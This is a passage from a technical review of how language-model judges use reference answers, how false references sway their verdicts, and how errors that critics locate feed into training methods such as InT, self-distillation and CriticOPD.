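### References the critic writes itself

If no trusted reference exists, a critic can solve the problem first and use its own answer. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 models, which judged answers from three weaker models. Each judged once with only the problem and the candidate's answer, and once with its own earlier answer as the reference.

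The effect depended on whether the judge's answer was right. On MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, the clearest improvement came when the judge had answered correctly and the candidate was wrong. In these cases, the judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.75 without their own answers and from 0.78 to 0.97 with them. These scores measure verdicts on answers, so they aren't comparable with ProcessBench scores. When the judge had answered incorrectly, having its own answer made its performance worse.

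Suppose a judge has wrongly answered 66 to the divisibility problem and compares its answer with the candidate's:

- If the candidate answers 67, the judge rejects a correct answer.
- If the candidate also answers 66, the judge accepts a wrong one. This is the same situation as certifying the candidate's own answer, but it arises naturally whenever the two models share an error.
- If the candidate answers 68, the judge rejects it correctly, but its explanation of the error may be wrong.

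Overall, judges on MMLU Pro benefited from this method if they could answer more than about half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues warn that the threshold will differ on other datasets.

A model can gain from a reference it wrote itself. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) hypothesizes that a judge without a reference can rely only on its own ability to solve the problem. If so, a self-written reference can't add knowledge, but it can make the judge use what it already knows. The ordinary prompt also told the judges to solve the problem first, but with the candidate's answer in view. Writing the reference separately may have kept the candidate's answer from influencing the judge's own.

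Lin and colleagues scored verdicts on final answers, so their results don't show whether a self-written solution improves localization. *Cliff* measured localization, and only one of the three models did clearly worse with its own solution than with a correct one.

### Judges that disregard the reference

In the physics studies, models relied too much on false references. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite problem. The researchers replaced the true reference with a false one and had 13 models judge short factual answers against it.

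One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The false reference answer was "Bing Russell", and the candidate gave the same answer. The judge wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the candidate wrong. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the judge's task was to compare the candidate with the reference, but the same verdict would be correct for a critic that looks for false claims.

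They made two kinds of false reference. A *random* swap used an answer of the same type from another question, as in the Mowgli example. For a *plausible* swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. The table shows how often five of the judges followed the false reference on a set of questions people had typed into Google.

| Judge | Rejected the true answer: random / plausible reference | Accepted the matching false answer: random / plausible reference |
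|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.7% / 96.6% | 26.8% / 71.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.8% / 93.9% | 50.3% / 80.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.6% / 97.0% | 98.7% / 99.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 88.7% / 83.7% | 50.6% / 96.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 83.6% / 93.8% | 98.2% / 99.3% |

These judges rarely accepted a true answer that conflicted with the false reference, which agrees with the physics studies. The results differ mostly on false answers that matched the reference. GPT-4o accepted only about a quarter of these when the reference was random. It seems to have accepted a candidate only if it agreed with both the reference and GPT-4o's own judgment.

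GPT-5 and the thinking version of Qwen3-30B accepted nearly every false answer that matched the reference. They are among the most reliable judges by the standard Lee and colleagues use, but a critic that behaved this way would approve almost any error that the reference shared.

### What may decide between deference and disregard

A false reference seems to mislead models much more when it is believable. GPT-4o accepted 71.2 percent of matching false answers when the reference was plausible, compared with 26.8 percent when it was random. A random swap can be absurd, while the false answers in the physics study were real mistakes by frontier models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a study of conflicts between what a model has learned and what it reads, cites similar evidence that models can recognize a crudely substituted name as implausible, but that in one experiment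 they followed fluent false passages 96 percent of the time. *MillStone* (2025) also cites evidence that reasonable-looking conflicts confuse models more than obvious factual errors do.

The strength of the model's own belief may matter too. Lee and colleagues found that judges had almost no difficulty following a false reference that matched what they already believed. The judges disregarded references more often when the false answer was a famous person, and less often when the question was about facts that change quickly. A critic usually has no memorized answer to a hard physics question, so it has less reason to distrust the reference.

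But models can follow a source that contradicts them even when they are confident in their own answer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five models followed a single passage at least 94 percent of the time, even on the questions where they were most certain. In the physics study, many critics passed an error that they had located exactly in a separate run. They hadn't seen their earlier verdict, though, so they may have missed the error rather than noticed it and deferred to the reference.

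Instructions have some effect. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge solely by the reference, random swaps lowered its accuracy by 22.5 percentage points instead of 37.3. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 40.3 points for random swaps but reduced it from 13.0 to 8.1 points for plausible ones. More reasoning may therefore help a model recognize an absurd reference but make it more likely to follow a believable one.

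GPT-5 and the thinking version of Qwen3-30B followed the reference much more consistently than most of the other judges, though size alone didn't make judges follow it more closely. They may be better at following instructions, which would also explain why Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro deferred so strongly to answers labeled "known correct".

Together, the studies suggest that a modern critic is most likely to defer to a reference when the problem is hard, the reference is plausible, and the prompt calls it correct. No study varied all three factors at once, and factual questions differ from physics solutions in many other ways. A direct test would give the same critic easy and hard problems, with plausible and absurd false references, and label each reference "known correct" in one run and "unverified" in another.

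### Safeguards

Removing references would avoid the problem, but it can make judging less reliable. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) studied questions about solar-cell materials. With the answer key, Qwen3-14B accepted 10.3 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.6 percent of correct ones. Without the key, neither it nor a smaller model could reliably tell correct answers from wrong ones. A better approach is to keep the reference but not base the verdict on it alone.

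#### A blind verdict first

The critic can judge the solution before it sees the reference. Yeadon and colleagues tested this by showing each critic the verdict it had reached without the reference, revealing the true answer, and letting it revise. Localization was 41.8 percent, the best of any condition.

The revisions still depended heavily on whether the answers matched. After seeing the true answer, critics reported errors in 93.8 percent of the previously passed solutions with a wrong answer, but in only 18.0 percent of those with a right answer and a false step. Yeadon and colleagues also compared how often critics withdrew reports after seeing the answer with how often they did so in a control where they reconsidered without it. Seeing the answer raised the withdrawal rate by 41.4 percentage points for false alarms, but also by 18.9 points for correct reports on solutions with right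 answers.

They tested this procedure only with true answers. A false answer that matched the candidate's would probably also lead critics to withdraw correct reports. Keeping the blind verdict on record would then help, because someone could examine the cases where the two verdicts differ. In the 98 cases where critics passed an error they had once located, the blind verdict contained the right step. But the blind verdict can't always overrule the later one, because critics without an answer found fault with about a third of the error-free solutions.

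The judge also has to give its first verdict without seeing the reference. Many prompts show the judge the reference and still tell it to solve the problem independently. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, uses a similar procedure and acknowledges that the belief a model states with the document in view isn't independent of the document. Asking for the first verdict in a separate call that leaves out the reference avoids this.

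#### Swapped-reference tests

Another safeguard is to measure how much a critic depends on its reference before relying on the critic's verdicts. The tester gives the critic the same solution several times, changing only the reference, and counts how often the verdict changes. Yeadon and colleagues recommend including this test in evaluations, and Lee and colleagues built their benchmark around the same idea. Both studies show that the test works as a measurement, but neither used it to correct a critic's verdicts.

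The false references should be believable. GPT-4o would have looked much more independent with random swaps than it did with plausible ones. Wrong answers that other models gave to the same question are a good source, because they resemble the errors a real reference might contain. The test should include both matching and conflicting references, since a critic that rejects everything would do well on one kind and badly on the other.

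The same method could check individual verdicts, though neither study tested this use. If a critic passes a solution with one reference and rejects it with another, its verdict depends on the reference and needs further checking. A stable verdict would be some evidence that the critic had examined the argument, although a critic that approved everything would also give stable verdicts.

#### A reason that stands without the reference

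The critic can also support each objection with evidence from the problem and the candidate. For example, it could reject the candidate's count of 17 multiples of 6 because 6 × 17 = 102, which is above 100. Another model can verify that without seeing the reference. Citing the reference's answer of 67 would not be enough to reject the count.

This could help with false alarms like the 165 in the physics study. The flagged steps were correct, so no valid argument could have shown them to be false, though a second model might still accept an invalid argument. The closest existing test is SCRIT's validation step, which also withholds the reference, but Tang and colleagues didn't measure how well it caught critiques based on wrong references.

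When a false reference matches the candidate, the critic can miss an error. The rule can't catch that error because the critic has made no objection to check. A blind verdict is more useful in that case.

Requiring a reason can also exclude valid objections if the rule accepts too few kinds of reason. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found a false equation in only 32.9 percent of failed solutions to a set of word problems. In the rest, every equation was true. One solution multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which is correct arithmetic but irrelevant to the question. A critic can justify rejecting that step by quoting the problem, so the rule should accept evidence from the problem's wording as well as calculations.

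Some objections need information from outside both the problem and the candidate. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 factual answers that were wrongly marked incorrect because the references were incomplete. Judges with only those references gave the answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges with independently retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. For a mathematical step, a program or a separate derivation might supply the outside information, as long as the model that writes it sees neither the reference nor the candidate.

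## Using located errors to train models

A critic's report on a failed solution can help train the solver, the model that wrote the solution. SCRIT used references to train a critic, but the methods below mostly train the solver. They address a weakness of training on final answers alone, which gives every step in a solution the same credit or blame.

### The same reward for every step

In reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, a model writes several solutions to each problem. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common method, GRPO, each solution's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward for that problem's solutions, usually rescaled. Training makes all the text of a solution more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

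Suppose a model writes four solutions to the divisibility problem. One correctly answers 67, and three round up and answer 66. The average reward is 0.25, so before rescaling the advantage is 0.75 for the correct solution and −0.25 for each of the others. In the three wrong solutions, the correct counts of 50 and 33 get the same −0.25 as the rounding error. If the correct solution begins with the same counts, its 0.75 cancels their three penalties. But if a correct step appears only in failed solutions, training makes it less likely. If all four solutions answer 66, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

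*Credit assignment* means working out how much each step contributed to the result. It matters most on hard problems. At the start of training on the Olympiad-level problems in *InT*, more than 80 percent of the groups contained no right answer. Many failed solutions still contained a lot of correct work, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the first error after the 50th step in more than 60 percent of failed solutions.

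In *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), an outside model finds the first wrong step in a failed solution, and the reward depends on the share of steps that come before it. The divisibility candidate goes wrong at step 3 of 4, so its share is one half. This distinguishes late errors from early ones but still gives the whole solution a single reward. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model being trained identifies the step where its own failed solution went wrong. InT (intervention training) also has the model write a better step.

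### Replacing the first critical error

InT works as follows:

1. A model attempts a hard problem and gets the wrong answer.
2. The same model receives the problem, a reference solution and its failed attempt, and checks the attempt step by step against the reference.
3. It names the first critical error, a false claim or fallacy that derails the reasoning and that later steps don't repair.
4. It writes one step, the *intervention*, to replace the error. The intervention sketches what to do next without giving the final answer.
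5. The model continues from the intervention 32 times. The researchers keep the intervention if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.
6. They fine-tune the model on the steps before the error and the intervention, but not on the continuation.
7. They then train the model with ordinary reinforcement learning.

For the divisibility candidate, the model would keep the counts of 50 and 33 and replace step 3 with one that finds the largest multiple of 6 up to 100.

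To see what the reference added, the researchers took 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts and had it continue from different points.

| Where the model continued from | Problems solved at least once in 32 tries | Share of tries that were right |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| The steps before the error | 31 | 0.07% |
| An intervention written without the reference | 47 | 0.17% |
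| An intervention written with the reference | 80 | 1.56% |
| A larger model's intervention, written with the reference | 101 | 2.87% |

Restarting just before the error did not help unless the model also had a better next step. Interventions written with the reference led to nine times as many right answers as those written without it. However, the comparison doesn't show whether the reference helped more in finding the error or in writing the replacement. The prompt instructs the model to revise any intervention that lacks an insight needed to solve the problem, so an intervention can pass on an idea from the reference as well as correct a mistake.

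The full method raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of Olympiad problems with short answers, by nearly 14 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone accounted for almost 12 of them.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Imitating reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 21.2% |
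| Interventions, then reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 34.9% |

In the paper's average, InT is 5.5 points ahead of ordinary reinforcement learning, but that average includes the training problems. On the four test sets alone, the lead is 3.0 points. The IMO-AnswerBench result comes from only 40 problems.

Training the model to imitate the reference solutions made it worse. The researchers suggest this is because the solutions are too unlike the model's own writing. Most of the text InT trains on is the model's own, because interventions are typically shorter than 200 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model writes one at a time), while full solutions average nearly 7,000.

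### Having a reference and comparing with it

Another approach, *on-policy self-distillation*, produces a training signal for every token. One model plays two roles. As the student, it writes a solution. As the teacher, it reads that solution with the reference in its prompt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. For the token yₜ, the difference is

Δₜ = log P(yₜ | problem, reference, earlier tokens) − log P(yₜ | problem, earlier tokens)

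If Δₜ is negative, the reference made the token less likely under the teacher, and training makes the student less likely to write it. This can correct errors only if Δₜ is negative where the solution goes wrong.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested whether it does. They measured how much the reference changed the teacher's predictions just after the first error, compared with the change after earlier correct text in the same solution. They then repeated the test, replacing the reference with a critique by a writer who had seen it. The critique quoted and explained each suspected error. The scores below are in standard deviations, and a score near zero means the teacher's predictions changed no more after the error than after correct text.

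| Model (as student and teacher) | Problems | Reference | Model's own critique | Stronger model's critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | DeepMath, hardest levels | +0.07 | +0.18 | +0.78 |
| Olmo-3-7B | DeepMath, hardest levels | −0.01 | +0.33 | +0.88 |
| Olmo-3-32B | DeepMath, hardest levels | +0.15 | +0.40 | +1.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ProcessBench | +0.18 | not tested | +1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | ProcessBench | +0.27 | not tested | +0.80 |

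When the teacher was given only the reference, no score was clearly above zero, even at the errors people had labeled in ProcessBench. The teacher did react at the error when it was given a critique.

Even with reference A in its prompt, a teacher reacting to the error in the divisibility problem would have to find the reference's 16 and the candidate's 17, recognize that they count the same thing and decide which is right, all while predicting the next token. A critic makes this comparison in writing, so the teacher then only has to match the quoted words "rounds up to 17" to the student's text.

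The effect of the stronger model's critiques overstates how much comparing solutions contributes, because that model is also better at finding errors. The model's own critiques are a fairer test, and their effect was about a quarter to two fifths as large. The ProcessBench test used only GPT-5's critiques, so it doesn't separate the benefit of comparing solutions from the benefit of a better critic.

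On ProcessBench, the evidence that critiques discourage the wrong text is weaker. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score based on Δₜ was −0.34 with the reference and −0.55 with the critique. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the score with the critique was +0.13, slightly in the wrong direction. It became negative only after Maniparambil and colleagues excluded the words the critique quoted. Quoting a mistake probably makes the same words more likely to recur.

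Maniparambil and colleagues did a small training run with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. On larger puzzles, GRPO alone reached 50.9 percent accuracy. Adding a teacher with the reference raised this by 5.8 points, and adding a teacher with a critique raised it by 5.5, so a signal that stays flat at the errors can still be useful for training. Using both kinds of teacher raised accuracy to 60.6 percent, or 59.3 percent when the model wrote its own critiques, so the critique added something that the reference had not.

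### Critiques based on the final answer

In ordinary distillation, the teacher is a separate and usually stronger model. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* shows that the teacher can make the same mistake as the student when it continues the student's solution. The researchers took 85 failed solutions by Qwen3-1.7B to problems that the teacher, Qwen3-4B, could usually solve. The teacher was right 82 percent of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29 percent when it continued from a late point in the student's solution. Half of its wrong continuations from that point ended in the student's wrong answer.

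The teacher could still recognize errors when asked to list them, even without the reference answer. Another model, Qwen3-8B, sorted the listed errors into new errors, errors propagated from an earlier step, restatements of an earlier wrong result, and false alarms. In the divisibility candidate, a closing line that repeats 66 would be a restatement. Between 73 and 81 percent of the listed errors were not false alarms. This percentage doesn't measure localization, because a critic that listed only that closing line would score 100 percent.

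The training method, CriticOPD, doesn't use this sorting. The teacher acts as the critic and lists the errors in the student's failed solution, using the reference answer but no worked solution. Given the critique and the answer, the student keeps its text through the last listed error and rewrites the rest. The teacher scores the rewrite with the critique in its prompt, and the student learns from those scores without the critique in its own prompt. InT removes the first error so that the model learns to avoid it, whereas CriticOPD leaves the errors in place so that the model learns to recover from them.

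Compared with ordinary distillation, CriticOPD raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.7 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and from 34.8 to 38.9 percent for Qwen3-0.6B. Tests with the larger student show what the feedback contributed:

- Without the reference answer, accuracy fell by 0.9 points.
- With the answer but no critique, it fell by 5.9 points, to below ordinary distillation.
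- With only a generic message that the solution contained errors, it fell by 1.5 points.

When a generic message replaced the explanation, the student still rewrote from the point the critic chose, and about two thirds of the gain remained. Much of the gain may therefore come from rewriting after an error while seeing a warning. Comparing these results with rewrites from randomly chosen starting points would show how much the exact location matters.

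### Training the verifier and then the solver

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, start by training the verifier. They have Qwen3-8B give feedback on a candidate solution while it can see a reference, then, as in SCRIT, train the same model to give similar feedback without the reference. They call the reference a solution, but their formulas define it as the ground-truth answer, so it is unclear how much worked reasoning the model saw.

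They then train a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. The solver writes a solution, revises it using the verifier's feedback, and earns a reward if its final answer is right. Its first attempts also improved, even without the verifier. Accuracy rose from 36.7 to 47.7 percent on problems that Qwen3-8B had originally solved less than a fifth of the time, and from 10.7 to 14.7 percent on problems it had never solved in 32 tries. Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain.

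Most of this improvement didn't require a verifier trained with references. Across both groups of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7 percent to 31.2 percent with the trained verifier and to 29.8 percent when the solver trained on its own feedback. The gap was larger after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3 percent with the trained verifier and 39.4 percent with self-written feedback.

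The verifier gives feedback in words, without a step number, and it can reject a wrong solution for the wrong reason. In one problem involving the time between 1 p.m. on March 15 and 9 a.m. on March 21, the trained verifier correctly rejected a solution but first said its figure of 140 hours was wrong. It then calculated the time itself, also got 140, and raised a different objection.

### What wrong locations do to training

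Suppose the critic in InT marks step 4 of the divisibility candidate as the first error instead of step 3. The false count of 17 in step 3 then stays in the fine-tuning text, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. If the critic marks step 2, the model learns to replace a correct count.

InT removes some of these cases by requiring at least one successful continuation. Without this filter, accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 7.7 to 5.1 percent in a test on 235 problems. Wrong locations may not explain the whole drop, because the filter also removes interventions that have the right location but no useful replacement step. An intervention with the wrong location can still pass because, as with rollout labels, the model may reach the right answer for another reason, such as a helpful hint in the intervention. The filter also discards a lot of data, since only 1,076 of about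 4,500 hard problems yielded an intervention that passed.

In the ProcessBench test by Maniparambil and colleagues, only critiques that pointed inside the human-labeled error made the student's wrong text less likely.

Researchers differ on how cautious the critic should be. CriticOPD tells the critic that "a wrong location is worse than none", and it uses ordinary distillation for solutions without a critique. Maniparambil and colleagues instead tell the critic to list up to five plausible locations so that it doesn't miss the real error, but this also makes the critique more likely to discourage correct steps.

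Incorrect step labels also harm reward models. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses a judge model to find steps whose rollout scores are too high because the model corrected itself later in the rollout. Lowering those scores and having the reward model refine its labels during training raised average F1 by up to 27 points over training on the original labels.

#### Errors shared within a group

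A verifier may make the same mistake on every solution in a group, in which case its errors don't average out. Xin (2026) studied this in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, using 24,998 groups of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-1.5B. The verifiers were rule-based programs that check final answers, not critics that locate wrong steps.

Xin reports a correlation of 0.530 between verifier errors within a group. At that correlation, the formula for effective votes gives eight solutions as much information about verifier error as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530) = 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. One likely reason is that solutions to the same problem often write the answer in the same form, so a program that can't parse that form rejects them all.

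The figure has several limits, most of which Xin acknowledges. It pools easy and hard problems, which can produce a correlation even if the errors on each problem are independent. An incomplete run with a compressed version of a 7-billion-parameter model gave 0.657. Xin trained no models, so the effect on training is unknown. Xin also calculated the correlation without the study's human labels, and doesn't clearly explain how the calculation separates a verifier's mistake from a solver's wrong answer. If it mixes the two, some of the correlation may only show that the solver repeatedly fails on hard problems.

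Critics that locate steps could share errors for a different reason, because they often compare every solution in a group with the same reference. If that reference were wrong, the critic could flag a correct step as an error in every solution that reached the right answer. Sampling more solutions would only add training examples with the same mistake.
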